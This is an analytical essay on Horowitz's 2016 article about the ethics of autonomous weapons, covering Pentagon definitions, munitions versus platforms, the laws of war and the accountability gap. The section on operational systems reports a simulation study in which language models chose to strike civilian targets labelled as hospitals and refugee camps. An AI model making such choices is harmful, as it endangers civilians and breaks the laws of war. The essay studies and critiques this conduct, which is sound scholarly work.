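# Michael Horowitz's 2016 essay on the ethics of autonomous weapons

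## The essay, its definition of an autonomous weapon and its three types

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets that nobody designated beforehand. *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* (2016), by Michael C. Horowitz, is an essay on whether such weapons raise moral problems that other weapons do not. It appeared in the Fall 2016 issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts & Sciences (volume 145, number 4, pages 25–36). In it, Horowitz thanks participants in an earlier workshop at West Point, the US Army's academy, for their comments. Horowitz, a political scientist, then taught at the University of Pennsylvania and had already worked for the US Department of Defense. He later returned to the department to direct its Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, which in 2023 rewrote the policy on autonomous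 weapons, including the definition that his essay borrows.

The debate over autonomous weapons was still new in 2016. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a ban, which drew wide attention because Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking signed it. The next year, more than a hundred countries and nongovernmental organisations discussed the subject for a week in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapons. Much of the public debate focused on American drone strikes. Horowitz thought this focus was too narrow because militaries also use robots to drive supply trucks and hunt for sea mines.

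Horowitz asks whether autonomous weapons would be more or less effective than other weapons, and whether anything inherent in them is a moral reason to develop or prohibit them. Most of the essay deals with three objections: that armies could not use the weapons while protecting life as the rules of war demand, that nobody could be held accountable for what the weapons do, and that a machine should not choose whom to kill, however well it chooses. He concludes that the strength of these objections depends on the type of weapon. Critics may overstate the danger of autonomous munitions such as missiles. The objections are stronger against autonomous vehicles and aircraft, and strongest against software that would run a war. He does not take a position on a ban, but urges that people stay central to warfare.

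Horowitz leaves two legal arguments out of the essay. One holds that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already requires a human to make each individual decision to kill. The other appeals to the Martens Clause, a passage in the Hague Conventions under which the principles of humanity and the public conscience protect people in war even where no specific rule applies. The omission matters because a reader persuaded by either argument would have grounds for a ban regardless of the differences between types.

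The essay uses terms from just war theory, the body of moral thought on when going to war is justified and how a war may be fought, mostly without defining them. *Jus ad bellum* concerns the decision to go to war. Among other things, a state needs a just cause and a right intention, meaning that it fights for that cause rather than using it as a pretext. *Jus in bello* concerns conduct during the war. Its central rule is discrimination, which lawyers call distinction. Soldiers must tell combatants from noncombatants and attack only combatants. An attack on a lawful target must also serve a military need and be proportionate, meaning that the expected civilian harm is not excessive relative to the military gain. Prisoners have a right to "benevolent quarantine", which means their captors may hold them out of the fight but may not punish them for having fought. A few means of war are *mala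 in se*, evil in themselves, and no good result makes them permissible. Biological weapons are a common example.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Horowitz takes his definitions from Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in November 2012. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Some autonomous weapons are human-supervised, meaning a person watches and can override them. This is often called having a human "on the loop". A semi-autonomous weapon is designed to engage only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that a person has selected. Horowitz's own definition covers weapons designed to select and engage targets "not previously designated by a human". He explains in a note that soldiers sometimes fire several munitions at several targets,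 and the wording presumably excludes such a salvo when a person has already chosen everything it will hit.

The phrase "select and engage" is ambiguous. A homing torpedo of the Second World War steered itself toward the noise of a ship. If steering toward whatever the sensor picks up counts as selecting, then, as Horowitz notes, autonomous weapons have existed since that war. One could equally say that the submarine's crew selected the ship and the torpedo found it. Which description is right depends a good deal on what the crew knew about the other ships in the water, and can't be settled from the torpedo's mechanism alone.

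Horowitz also limits the category to weapons that work in appreciably different ways from today's, a condition he finds nearly everyone in the debate accepts. This is hard to reconcile with his own examples, since he later names two systems already in service, a naval gun and a radar-hunting missile called the Harpy, as arguably autonomous weapons.

Other definitions set different thresholds for autonomy. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?* quotes a 2011 definition from Britain's Ministry of Defence that reserved the term for systems able to understand "higher level intent and direction", which would exclude every system armies then owned. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) calls a system "semi-autonomous" if a human supervises it and can interrupt it, whereas the Pentagon counts a weapon as autonomous if it picks its own targets under supervision. People who agree on how a weapon works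 can therefore still classify it differently.

The 2023 revision of the directive cleared up part of this. Scharre (2023), who had led the group that drafted the original, went through the new text line by line in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. The revision kept the core definition but changed "human operator" to "operator", and added a glossary entry specifying that an operator is a person. The main improvement was a definition of "specific target group", which Scharre considered the most significant clarification in the document. The term covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a particular model of tank, so a missile that a crew sends against one formation is semi-autonomous, while a missile sent to find any tank of a given model is autonomous. Horowitz, briefing reporters for the Pentagon, called the revision "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023).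 Both descriptions seem fair, because the new text banned no type of weapon but classified as autonomous a kind of missile whose status had been unclear.

A weapon's classification also depends on how it is used. "Fire and forget" missiles, which guide themselves after launch, stay semi-autonomous as long as crews follow tactics that make it likely that the missile's sensor will detect only the targets they chose when it switches on. Presumably the same missile would not count as semi-autonomous if a crew fired it into a crowded sky without choosing a target.

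The definition was disputed again in 2026. On 5 June a presidential memorandum ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within ninety days and review it every year after that. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary to ask what safeguards would accompany any revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment over the use of force. No revised text appears to have been published by early December.

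The debate over what the update should contain is partly about software. In *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande propose that the term should cover any "agent" able to select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software that commands other weapons. They reason that the lethal decision is increasingly made in that software rather than in the drone that carries the explosive. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers an update that keeps the existing distinction, which is based on who selects the target. The CSIS proposal is imprecise, because Bondar and Mande add that it would cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", a much wider class than agents that select and engage targets. That class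 includes programs that only recommend targets to an officer and programs that route fuel.

### Munitions, platforms and operational systems

Horowitz divides autonomous weapons into three types rather than trying to resolve the dispute over how to define them. He hopes the moral issues will be easier to see by considering each type separately.

An autonomous munition would be a single missile or bomb that finds a target the person launching it had not picked. Horowitz compares it with the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that many air forces carry. The pilot usually cannot see the enemy aircraft and decides to fire based on long-range radar data. After launch, the missile uses its own navigation and radar to find and destroy the target. Hardly anyone objects to the AMRAAM, and Horowitz classes it as semi-autonomous because the pilot has picked the aircraft.

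A platform is a vehicle, ship, aircraft or gun system that selects targets and fires munitions at them. The closest existing example in 2016 was the close-in weapon system, a rapid-fire gun that protects ships and bases; the American version is the Phalanx. Normally an operator identifies each incoming missile or plane and fires. When more arrive than a person can handle, the operator switches on an automatic mode in which the computer picks targets and shoots, and another switch stops it. Horowitz wrote in 2016 that autonomous platforms did not yet exist, with these guns "arguably" an exception. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, no longer hedges and treats the Phalanx as an autonomous weapon, in service since 1980 and recently used in the Red Sea against missiles fired by Yemen's Houthi movement. In early 2026 he told Jordan Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v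 Hegseth*, that some forty militaries had deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s.

To illustrate the kind of platform that worried people in 2016, Horowitz asks the reader to imagine a Reaper, the American armed drone, unchanged on the outside but with software that lets it fly around the world, look for a particular person or group and fire missiles at them. At the time, no military appeared to be planning to build one.

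An operational system is software that replaces commanders and their staff. In Horowitz's scenario, a person who has decided to fight, or is still deciding, switches the system on. It then estimates the chance of winning, chooses whether to attack, plans the operation and directs people or robots to carry out particular attacks. On a strict reading, software that plans a battle for human soldiers does not meet the essay's definition of an autonomous weapon, because it does not engage targets itself. Horowitz remarks that it would be odd for a machine to replace the general while humans on the ground still chose whom to shoot.

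### How well the three types hold up

Horowitz's categories reflect a real difference. A missile destroys itself in its first engagement, so a launch error leads to only one strike, while a platform that misidentifies a bus can repeat the mistake a minute later. Horowitz also thinks the decision itself changes with platforms, because the machine begins "calculating whether to use force".

But Horowitz supplies a counterexample, a cruise missile that could loiter for days instead of hours, travel around the world and attack particular individuals or ships when they meet certain criteria. It is formally a munition, but in most morally important respects it is like the imagined Reaper, except that it does not return, because the person who launched it may know nothing about where or when it will strike or who will be nearby. Horowitz grants that such a missile would raise further questions,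 and he takes it to show that geography and time affect whether a weapon is appropriate. He also allows that a platform confined to a small area in a clear war zone may be unobjectionable.

If so, time and area may deserve more weight than type. The Pentagon's rules have moved in that direction. The 2012 directive required a weapon to complete its engagements within a period consistent with its commander's intentions, and the 2023 version added a geographic limit. On Scharre's reading, the department may not field an autonomous weapon that is unbounded in either respect, which would rule out both the roving missile and the roving Reaper unless someone limited how long and where they could operate. Who chooses the target also matters. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) points out that a drone is not autonomous in the Pentagon's sense if it circles, even for a long time, while waiting for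 the right moment to hit a target that a person has already chosen.

In the 2025 article Horowitz ranks cases by difficulty and hardly mentions the old types. His rule of thumb is that the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to see an autonomous weapon working properly. He finds an air-to-air missile that identifies enemy aircraft by computer vision fairly easy to accept. An uncrewed combat aircraft with orders to attack enemy bombers is harder. A tank that fights on its own is a platform like the aircraft, but it is among the hardest things to build and test because of the variety of circumstances and targets it could meet.

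Horowitz judges autonomous munitions mildly because a person still launches the missile and decides, on "presumably sufficient information", whether firing is necessary. He sees little moral difference between an autonomous missile, a semi-autonomous one and "arguably even a bullet". But if the person knows which targets the missile will hit, then a human has designated them, and by the essay's definition the missile is not autonomous. If the person knows only the kind of target and the area, the missile is autonomous, but the bullet is a poor comparison because bullets do not search for targets. Horowitz comes close to admitting this problem in note 36, where he says that autonomous munitions may not be autonomous weapons at all, depending on the definition.

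Horowitz's verdict is mild partly because of how he sorts the weapons. The munitions that look harmless are largely those that barely qualify as autonomous weapons, and he sets the alarming type aside as futuristic. Part of the verdict still holds, however. His closing example is a missile programmed to attack a class of target, such as landing craft, within a given area. Since 2023, that missile has clearly been an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's wording, so it is a substantive claim that a human makes enough of the choice by picking the class of target, the place and a short period. The claim is plausible off a defended beach in wartime, where almost anything shaped like a landing craft belongs to the enemy, but not at all plausible for pickup trucks in a town, even though the missile would be a munition in both places.

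### What exists in late 2026

Autonomous munitions are now practical. Horowitz told Schneider that developers can train an image classifier on a target such as Russian tanks and put it on a loitering munition, which flies to an area and checks objects until it finds a match. Some Ukrainian drones already finish an attack by themselves after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. CSIS describes a Russian drone, the V2U, as fully autonomous, but also says that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end" autonomy. These statements are compatible only because the second uses a stricter standard, which requires the machine to plan its route, navigate without GPS, find the target and choose how to strike it. A weapon can do much less than that and still meet the Pentagon's definition.

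Defensive guns remain the established case of an autonomous platform. Horowitz wrote in 2025 that the US Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, drones that fly alongside a crewed jet, were designed to do much of the flying themselves while a human pilot oversaw any use of force. A version that attacks bombers on its own was his thought experiment. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants a new command for unmanned forces to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. This suggests where money and senior posts are going, but it isn't evidence that anyone has fielded an autonomous Reaper.

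Operational systems have changed most. In 2016 Horowitz judged them "far from the technological range of the possible" and knew of none even in research and development. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American commanders were using Palantir's Maven Smart System. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports a description of the software that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave at a Palantir conference. Maven combined radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, identified the friendly unit best placed to strike a given target, and generated courses of action that specified the line of attack and the munitions. According to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*, an officer reviews the ranked options and either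 authorises a strike or forwards the file for further approval.

Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as had been possible before it, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the total after a month at 13,000, or roughly 430 a day.

Maven does part of what the essay's operational system would do. It matches weapons to targets, which is staff work, but President Trump gave the order to go to war. Bondar and Mande at CSIS also rate its planning lower than Stanley does. They describe a tool for intelligence and targeting that does not plan missions or direct thousands of unmanned vehicles in real time. The former US official Steven Feldstein told O'Connor, nine months into an unresolved war, that such systems also do not address whether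 more strikes bring victory closer.

Maven differs in the authority it has. DefenseScoop reported that Admiral Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said humans "will always make final decisions" on what to shoot and when. If that holds in practice, Maven is a decision-support system and falls outside the essay's definition of an autonomous weapon. Horowitz had allowed for this outcome, since he doubted that militaries would hand planning over to algorithms but thought algorithms might become "supplemental sources of information".

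Horowitz's reassurance that the technology was remote has weakened. Much of the software for choosing and assigning individual strikes now exists, and an officer's approval is the main step between a recommendation and a decision. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. That rate makes the quality of the approval matter much more than it did when this category of weapon was hypothetical, though the rate alone does not show that approval is hasty, since many officers work in parallel and planners can prepare target lists before a war begins.

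Horowitz's priorities have shifted accordingly. In 2016 he wrote that munitions and platforms were the systems that needed deeper thought over the next several years. In early 2026 he told Schneider that he was not very worried about a rogue drone swarm, at least in American hands, and that the greater danger was senior leaders who know little about AI and trust its advice too much.

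## Whether autonomous weapons can be used within the laws of war

Critics argue that no army could use autonomous weapons lawfully. The laws of war let soldiers use force only against combatants, and only when a military purpose requires it. Telling a combatant from a civilian often depends on reading a situation, which machines do badly, and machines also fail in conditions their programmers did not foresee. They conclude that an army relying on these weapons will kill people whom the rules protect, and won't be able to predict when. Horowitz separates the worry about discrimination from the worry about controllability, which is how far a weapon's users can predict and limit what it does.

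Human Rights Watch made this case in *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban before anyone built such weapons. One of its examples is a mother who runs after her two children, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier could recognise her fear and hold fire, while a machine might detect only a person running toward it and two armed figures. A better camera might help the machine distinguish a toy gun from a rifle, but it would not give the machine the soldier's knowledge of how frightened parents behave.

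Horowitz gives the example of an enemy who is putting down a weapon or looks about to give up. A soldier might feel empathy and not shoot, whereas a robot would follow its order. The example combines two situations that the law treats differently. Killing an enemy who has clearly surrendered is a crime, so a machine that can't recognise surrender will break the law. An enemy who only looks close to surrendering is still a lawful target, so a machine could obey the law completely and still kill people whom decent soldiers would spare. Devitt's *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) retells a story of such restraint from Paul Scharre, who served with a sniper team in Afghanistan. A little girl herding goats circled the team and radioed its position to the Taliban. Scharre and his comrades did not target her, though a machine might have done so legally.

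Controllability is another problem. Software follows its programming more reliably than a person follows orders, but Horowitz notes that this reliability can make it fragile in situations outside that programming. If several countries deploy autonomous weapons, the weapons will also react to one another. He compares the extreme case to the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices that he attributes to high-frequency trading algorithms. Two armed drone patrols on a disputed border could similarly react to each other's movements by opening fire before any officer understood what had started it. The comparison may even be too mild, because stock exchanges can pause trading and cancel bad trades, whereas armies at war have no shared authority that can halt the fighting, and a missile strike can't be undone.

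### Arkin's argument and the comparison with soldiers

The best-known reply comes from the roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He expects machines to behave better than soldiers, though not perfectly. A robot has no life to protect, so it can hold fire until it is sure of its target, even if the enemy destroys it first. It feels no anger or fear, and it could carry sensors that people lack and combine reports from many sources faster than a person can. It also need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", the tendency under stress to fit new information to what one already believes. Arkin cites this as a likely factor in 1988, when the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Robots working alongside soldiers could also report the soldiers' crimes, and their presence might deter some.

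Arkin's evidence about human conduct relies heavily on a 2006 US Surgeon General's Office survey of American soldiers and Marines in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants, which meant damaging property or hitting or kicking someone unnecessarily. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. Some 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Asked whether they would turn in a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant, 45% of the soldiers and 60% of the Marines did not say that they would.

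The survey is good evidence that anger makes soldiers behave worse, but weaker evidence for the wider argument. Many civilians die in war because someone misidentified them, or because a commander accepted their deaths as a side effect of hitting a lawful target. A machine that feels no anger can still misidentify people, and Arkin lists better-than-human recognition of combatants among the "daunting problems" that remain.

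Rage doesn't explain every massacre either. Arkin himself includes ethnic cleansing, collective punishment and strategic advantage among the reasons people kill civilians in war, and he describes such thinking as alien to artificial intelligence. But these motives often belong to the people who give the orders. A machine without feelings would carry out an order to clear a village, without the reluctance that leads some soldiers to refuse. Designers could build machines that could refuse such orders, though armies might not want them.

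In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, a later reply to Human Rights Watch, Arkin holds that machines can eventually outperform soldiers, "but not soon and not easily". He limits this claim to narrow, well-defined situations in wars between states and excludes the counterinsurgency campaigns of the time. His laboratory had tested its prototype only in simulation, and the problem of recognising people who were out of the fight was still unsolved. He supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards, but disagreed with Human Rights Watch about banning the weapons before research had shown whether they could protect civilians better.

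Horowitz concludes from this debate that autonomous weapons should be compared with existing weapons in realistic scenarios. For example, a weapon unable to respect benevolent quarantine for prisoners would violate a core principle of just war, but he expects responsible militaries not to use it where that inability would matter. Bombers can't take prisoners either, but people don't consider all bombers unlawful for that reason.

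The comparison is sensible, but the result depends heavily on what the weapon is compared with. An autonomous drone looks humane next to the area bombing of the Second World War, but perhaps worse than a drone whose pilot can watch the target until impact. In early 2026 Horowitz told Schneider that the ethical arguments were "not that persuasive" against a system that hits a specific target more effectively than a tired 18-year-old, provided a human remains responsible. That is fair if the 18-year-old is the real alternative. Deptula (2023), in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, goes further and argues that such weapons will improve the ethical use of force, given responsible design, suitable control measures and experienced operators. This argument does not cover an army that lacks any of these.

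### Whether militaries avoid unpredictable weapons

Much of the essay's reassurance about autonomous weapons depends on military self-interest. Horowitz reports the argument that armies are unlikely to deploy inherently unpredictable weapons because they would accomplish fewer missions than the alternatives. He made this argument himself to Schneider in 2026, saying that "nobody wants their weapons to work more than militaries". The argument assumes that armies want reliable weapons, that they can detect faults before a weapon enters service, and that they have other weapons to use.

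Armies want weapons that work, but to a commander a weapon works if it destroys the enemy and spares the commander's own troops. A drone that hits every truck on a supply road is reliable in this sense even if some of the trucks carry refugees. Self-interest gives an army reason to protect civilians only where their deaths would cause it trouble, for instance with its allies or its own courts. Horowitz also conceded to Schneider that an unreliable drone swarm might be a worry with some militaries.

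Trials reveal some faults. A Ukrainian pilot named Bohdan, whose unit had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and did badly with moving targets, such as a vehicle on uneven ground. But pilots notice misses more readily than hits on the wrong vehicle, which can pass for successes, especially once the video has cut out. No test range can reproduce a military flash crash either, because that would depend on enemy software that the testers don't have. Horowitz told Schneider that it is hard even to work out how to test language models for uses such as weapons.

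Horowitz makes the assumption about alternatives in note 23, where he writes that the argument is particularly strong because remotely piloted drones exist. Jamming in Ukraine has weakened that assumption. The typical attack drone there carries a camera and an explosive, and its pilot steers by watching live video. Russian jammers break the radio link, often when the drone is close to its target.

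Ukrainian developers responded with software that takes over for the last part of the flight. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes it as a standalone product that works on various drones. The pilot flies toward the target and identifies it in the video, and a neural network on the drone recognises the object and locks on to it. If the link fails, the software keeps tracking the object and steers the drone into it. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) found that these drones generally still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, still described pilots flying by hand, with neural networks recognising objects and steering the final stretch.

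Under the Pentagon's definition, a drone that loses its link and finishes an attack on the target its pilot chose is semi-autonomous. If it instead picks another target from a stored list of permitted ones, it is autonomous. In both cases nobody can call off the attack if a child walks into view or the enemy raises a white flag. But the period without control is short, since a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers its last kilometre in 36 seconds.

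The evidence on accuracy is encouraging. Breaking Defense quotes an estimate from the CSIS report that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of attacks from 10–20% to around 70–80%. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot called Mex says his unit could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away without the software's guidance. These reports concern hits on intended targets and include no count of civilians hit by mistake, the figure central to the dispute between Arkin and Human Rights Watch. Better guidance may well reduce stray explosions, but a high success rate doesn't show that the software rarely picks the wrong object.

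Armies can also counter jamming by controlling drones through a cable. In 2023 T. X. Hammes wrote in the Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice* that the contest between drones and jammers led logically to full autonomy. Yet Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that drones trailing a fibre-optic cable, which have no radio signal to jam, now make up 70% of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Pilots can thus still control drones remotely despite jamming, within the limits of the cable. Where a cable can't reach or breaks, a commander may have to choose between a drone that finishes the attack alone and one that probably misses. Armies in that position will accept autonomy that performs worse than a pilot with a clear signal, because it only has to perform better than a pilot who has lost the signal.

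### The Harpy and the radar on the school

The Harpy shows why predictability does not guarantee lawful use. According to Hammes in the Atlantic Council article, more than ten countries operate this Israeli weapon. Before launch, its crew programs it to fly to an area and search for a class of target by its electromagnetic emissions. It dives into any matching radar it detects. Horowitz observes that it will do so whether the radar is on a military base or on top of a school. He says this may be a problem, but argues that the weapon's simple algorithm keeps it from being inherently unpredictable.

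Horowitz is right about the mechanism. An enemy air-defence radar is a lawful target even at a school, so attacking it there does not mean mistaking a civilian object for a military one. But the school changes the expected civilian harm and therefore whether the attack is proportionate, which the Harpy cannot assess. The crew must judge proportionality at launch for every radar the weapon might find.

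How well the crew can foresee what the Harpy will destroy depends on what they know about the area and how long that knowledge stays true. Over open desert, or a coast with a few mapped radar sites, they may know enough. But the Harpy can search for a long time, and an enemy could drive a mobile radar into a schoolyard after launch. The weapon would then work as designed but destroy something the crew had not foreseen. Older radar-hunting missiles also can't detect what surrounds a radar, as Horowitz pointed out to Schneider, but a pilot normally fires them at a particular radar and the flight is brief. Software that recognised schools and hospitals would reduce the danger, though it would also leave more of the decision to the machine.

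### How the objection applies to each type

Horowitz finds that autonomous munitions pose no control problems beyond those of current weapons, and adds that autonomy may help a missile reach the right target. The example of the Harpy supports this conclusion only when the search is short and the crew knows the area. He also expects armies to avoid autonomous munitions unless they are demonstrably better than semi-autonomous ones. Jamming makes it much easier for them to meet that standard.

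Horowitz expects the risk from platforms to grow as the machine has to do more "work" to tell targets apart. He rates drones that patrol for insurgents as much riskier than a platform confined to a clear war zone, because a warship has a recognisable shape, whereas an insurgent may differ from a farmer only in what they are doing and why. Arkin, the leading advocate of such machines, draws nearly the same boundary when he leaves counterinsurgency out of his near-term goals. Because the two agree, the verdict on platforms is the most secure of the three.

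Horowitz worries that software in operational systems could weigh risks in novel ways and produce plans that follow from its programming but surprise the people carrying them out. He could only speculate about this in 2016, but *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested it on three language models, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. Each model ran 30 simulated crises, ten in each of three regions. In each crisis, the model controlled six fictional countries for 14 turns, choosing up to three actions per country each turn from a menu of 30. Half the actions on the menu were strikes, divided equally among military targets, "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, and civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps.

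All three models sometimes attacked civilian targets:

| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Average civilian strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 |

LLaMA-3.1 struck civilian targets in significantly more simulations than the other two models, which did not differ significantly from each other. Only LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 differed significantly in their average number of strikes. Drinkall also gave each dual-use or civilian target a harm score based on deaths in past attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average score per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

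These results are worrying partly because the menu labelled the targets. The models chose an option that named a hospital, so they had not mistaken it for a barracks. Being free of rage and fatigue was evidently not enough to prevent this, although Arkin proposed robots with strict legal limits built in, which these models lacked.

The percentages are easy to misread. Six countries could each take three actions in each of 14 turns, or up to 252 actions per simulation, so even LLaMA-3.1's civilian strikes were at most about 1.4% of the possible actions. Drinkall acknowledges that the models may have been more aggressive because half the available actions were strikes, and the experiment had no human group for comparison. The models' makers have since replaced all three. The experiment is a good reason to test planning software before an army relies on it, but it can't show whether such software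 would choose worse targets than a human staff.

### Going to war

Horowitz thinks autonomous weapons are unlikely to cause problems under *jus ad bellum*, the rules on when a state may go to war, except for the risk that they will make war so easy that leaders see no downside to unjust wars. This exception is large, because fear of casualties helps restrain elected governments, and machines that fight in soldiers' place weaken that fear. Horowitz notes that artillery and manned aircraft once raised similar concerns and that some people already think drones make war too easy. Autonomy would add to the effect because an army would no longer need a pilot for each aircraft. Making force easier to use also helps a country defend itself, so the argument supports stronger political checks on going to war more than it supports the view that the weapons are wrong in every use.

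The other argument is that machines can't have intentions, so a war fought by machines can't meet the requirement of right intention. Horowitz replies that this reasoning would also condemn precision-guided weapons, which use computers for targeting and guidance and have greatly reduced civilian suffering. He adds that presumably nobody wants to return to the "dumb bombs" of the Second World War.

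This reply doesn't answer the critic's objection that an autonomous weapon may carry out a particular strike that no person intended. When a pilot fires a guided missile at a chosen bridge, a person intends to destroy that bridge and the computer only helps. The good results of guided weapons don't answer the objection either, because right intention concerns why a state fights, not how well the fighting turns out.

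A better answer is that the requirement applies to whoever decides to go to war. A government can go to war to repel an invasion even if some of its soldiers fight only for pay, and its missiles don't need intentions. The objection therefore fails for munitions and platforms. It would hold against an operational system that itself decided whether to fight, because the decision would be made by something that, on the critic's premise, can't intend anything. Horowitz sets that case aside as technologically implausible.

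## Who is accountable when an autonomous weapon kills wrongly

An army that uses any weapon for long enough will kill people it should have spared. A court can try a soldier who does this. Critics of autonomous weapons argue that there may be nobody to try when a machine picks the target, and they call this the accountability gap.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, gave the argument its best-known form. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The machine has not mistaken them for anyone else. It has a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should face one here. His argument runs:

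1. An army may fight only in ways that allow someone to bear responsibility, justly, for the deaths it causes, above all the deaths of civilians.
2. When an autonomous weapon commits an atrocity, the candidates are the people who programmed it, the officer who ordered its use, and the machine.
3. None of them can justly bear the responsibility.
4. So it is wrong to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow defends the first premise partly as a matter of respect. He argues that killing people when nobody will accept responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He also has a practical reason, which is that nobody can prosecute a breach of the rules of war without a person to charge. He makes an exception for accidents, condemning only means of war that typically leave nobody responsible. He thinks anti-personnel mines are an example.

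The third premise depends on a link between autonomy and responsibility. Sparrow holds that if an agent acts on its own ends, nobody else is responsible for what it does. The programmers built a machine to make its own choices, so they cannot fairly be held responsible for a choice they neither intended nor could foresee. The officer who sent it out is in much the same position. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer.

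Sparrow means more by "autonomous" than Horowitz does. The weapon he has in mind acts on something like its own beliefs and desires, which it revises as it learns. He says that weapons that can only pursue a target after launch raise no new ethical questions. The Phalanx gun is autonomous by the Pentagon's definition, but the sailor who switches it to automatic knows what it will shoot at, so Sparrow's accountability gap doesn't arise. Sparrow's argument therefore applies to fewer weapons than Horowitz's essay covers. It could still apply to learning software without desires if its users can't predict what it will do.

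### The robot soldier in the building

Horowitz illustrates the argument with a single incident. During a counterinsurgency campaign, a commander sends a robot soldier to clear a building where insurgents may be hiding, and it executes noncombatants indiscriminately. The programmer may never have imagined the situation, and the commander may not have been able to reasonably predict what the robot did.

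Whether anyone is to blame depends on details the example leaves open. A programmer who never imagined families inside a building was careless, since insurgents often hide where families live. If trials had shown that the robot misread people lying on the floor, and the commander sent it in without looking at the results, the commander was reckless. There is an accountability gap only if the developers tested the robot properly, the commander used it as instructed, and it still did something none of them had reason to expect. That could certainly happen, but it is a narrower case than "a robot committed a war crime".

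More people are involved than Sparrow's list suggests. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military can solve the problem by spreading responsibility across the chain of command. In the robot's case, that might include the official who accepted inadequate testing and the general who set the rules for house searches. This is a realistic account of how military disasters happen. But each person's share of responsibility may be too small for a court to convict anyone, even when their combined failures cause a massacre.

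### Whether the weapon is only a tool

Horowitz writes that part of the trouble is that people imagine autonomous weapons as agents rather than tools. Whoever fires or activates one must still ensure that it will behave properly, "to the best of anyone's ability to predict". Filler defends the same view in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*. The law has never required a rifle to intend to kill, because the intention belongs to the person who uses it. A commander who fields a system that nobody can reliably understand is to blame for doing so. On this view, any accountability gap comes from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice", not from the technology.

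Filler compares the commander with the captain of an American warship, who answers for a collision even if she was asleep in her cabin. The comparison is helpful, but it also shows that "responsible" has more than one meaning. The Navy may relieve the captain of command because answering for the ship is part of her job, but that does not make her guilty of killing the sailors who drowned. Likewise, an officer who lost a post over the robot soldier would have answered for the deaths as the captain does, not as a murderer answers for a murder.

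*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply to Sparrow in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, argues that his position is incoherent because his machine makes genuine decisions but bears no responsibility for them. On the paper's view, the machine is responsible if its decisions are genuine, and otherwise they trace back to people. This is a good objection to Sparrow's strongest language about machines with values of their own, but a weaker one to the robot soldier. A machine with no more agency than a thermostat can still surprise everyone who built it, and tracing its behaviour back to people does not show that any of them was at fault.

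The political theorist Toni Erskine has raised another weakness of the tool view, which is that people may not treat the machine as a tool. Commanders can come to accept its output as a verdict. Filler reports that Erskine considers this abdication rather than delegation, and it gives commanders a "synthetic scapegoat" for whatever follows. Erskine's point leaves humans responsible, as the tool view does, but it weakens the reassurance this is supposed to give critics, because a person who is fully responsible on paper may have stopped exercising that responsibility.

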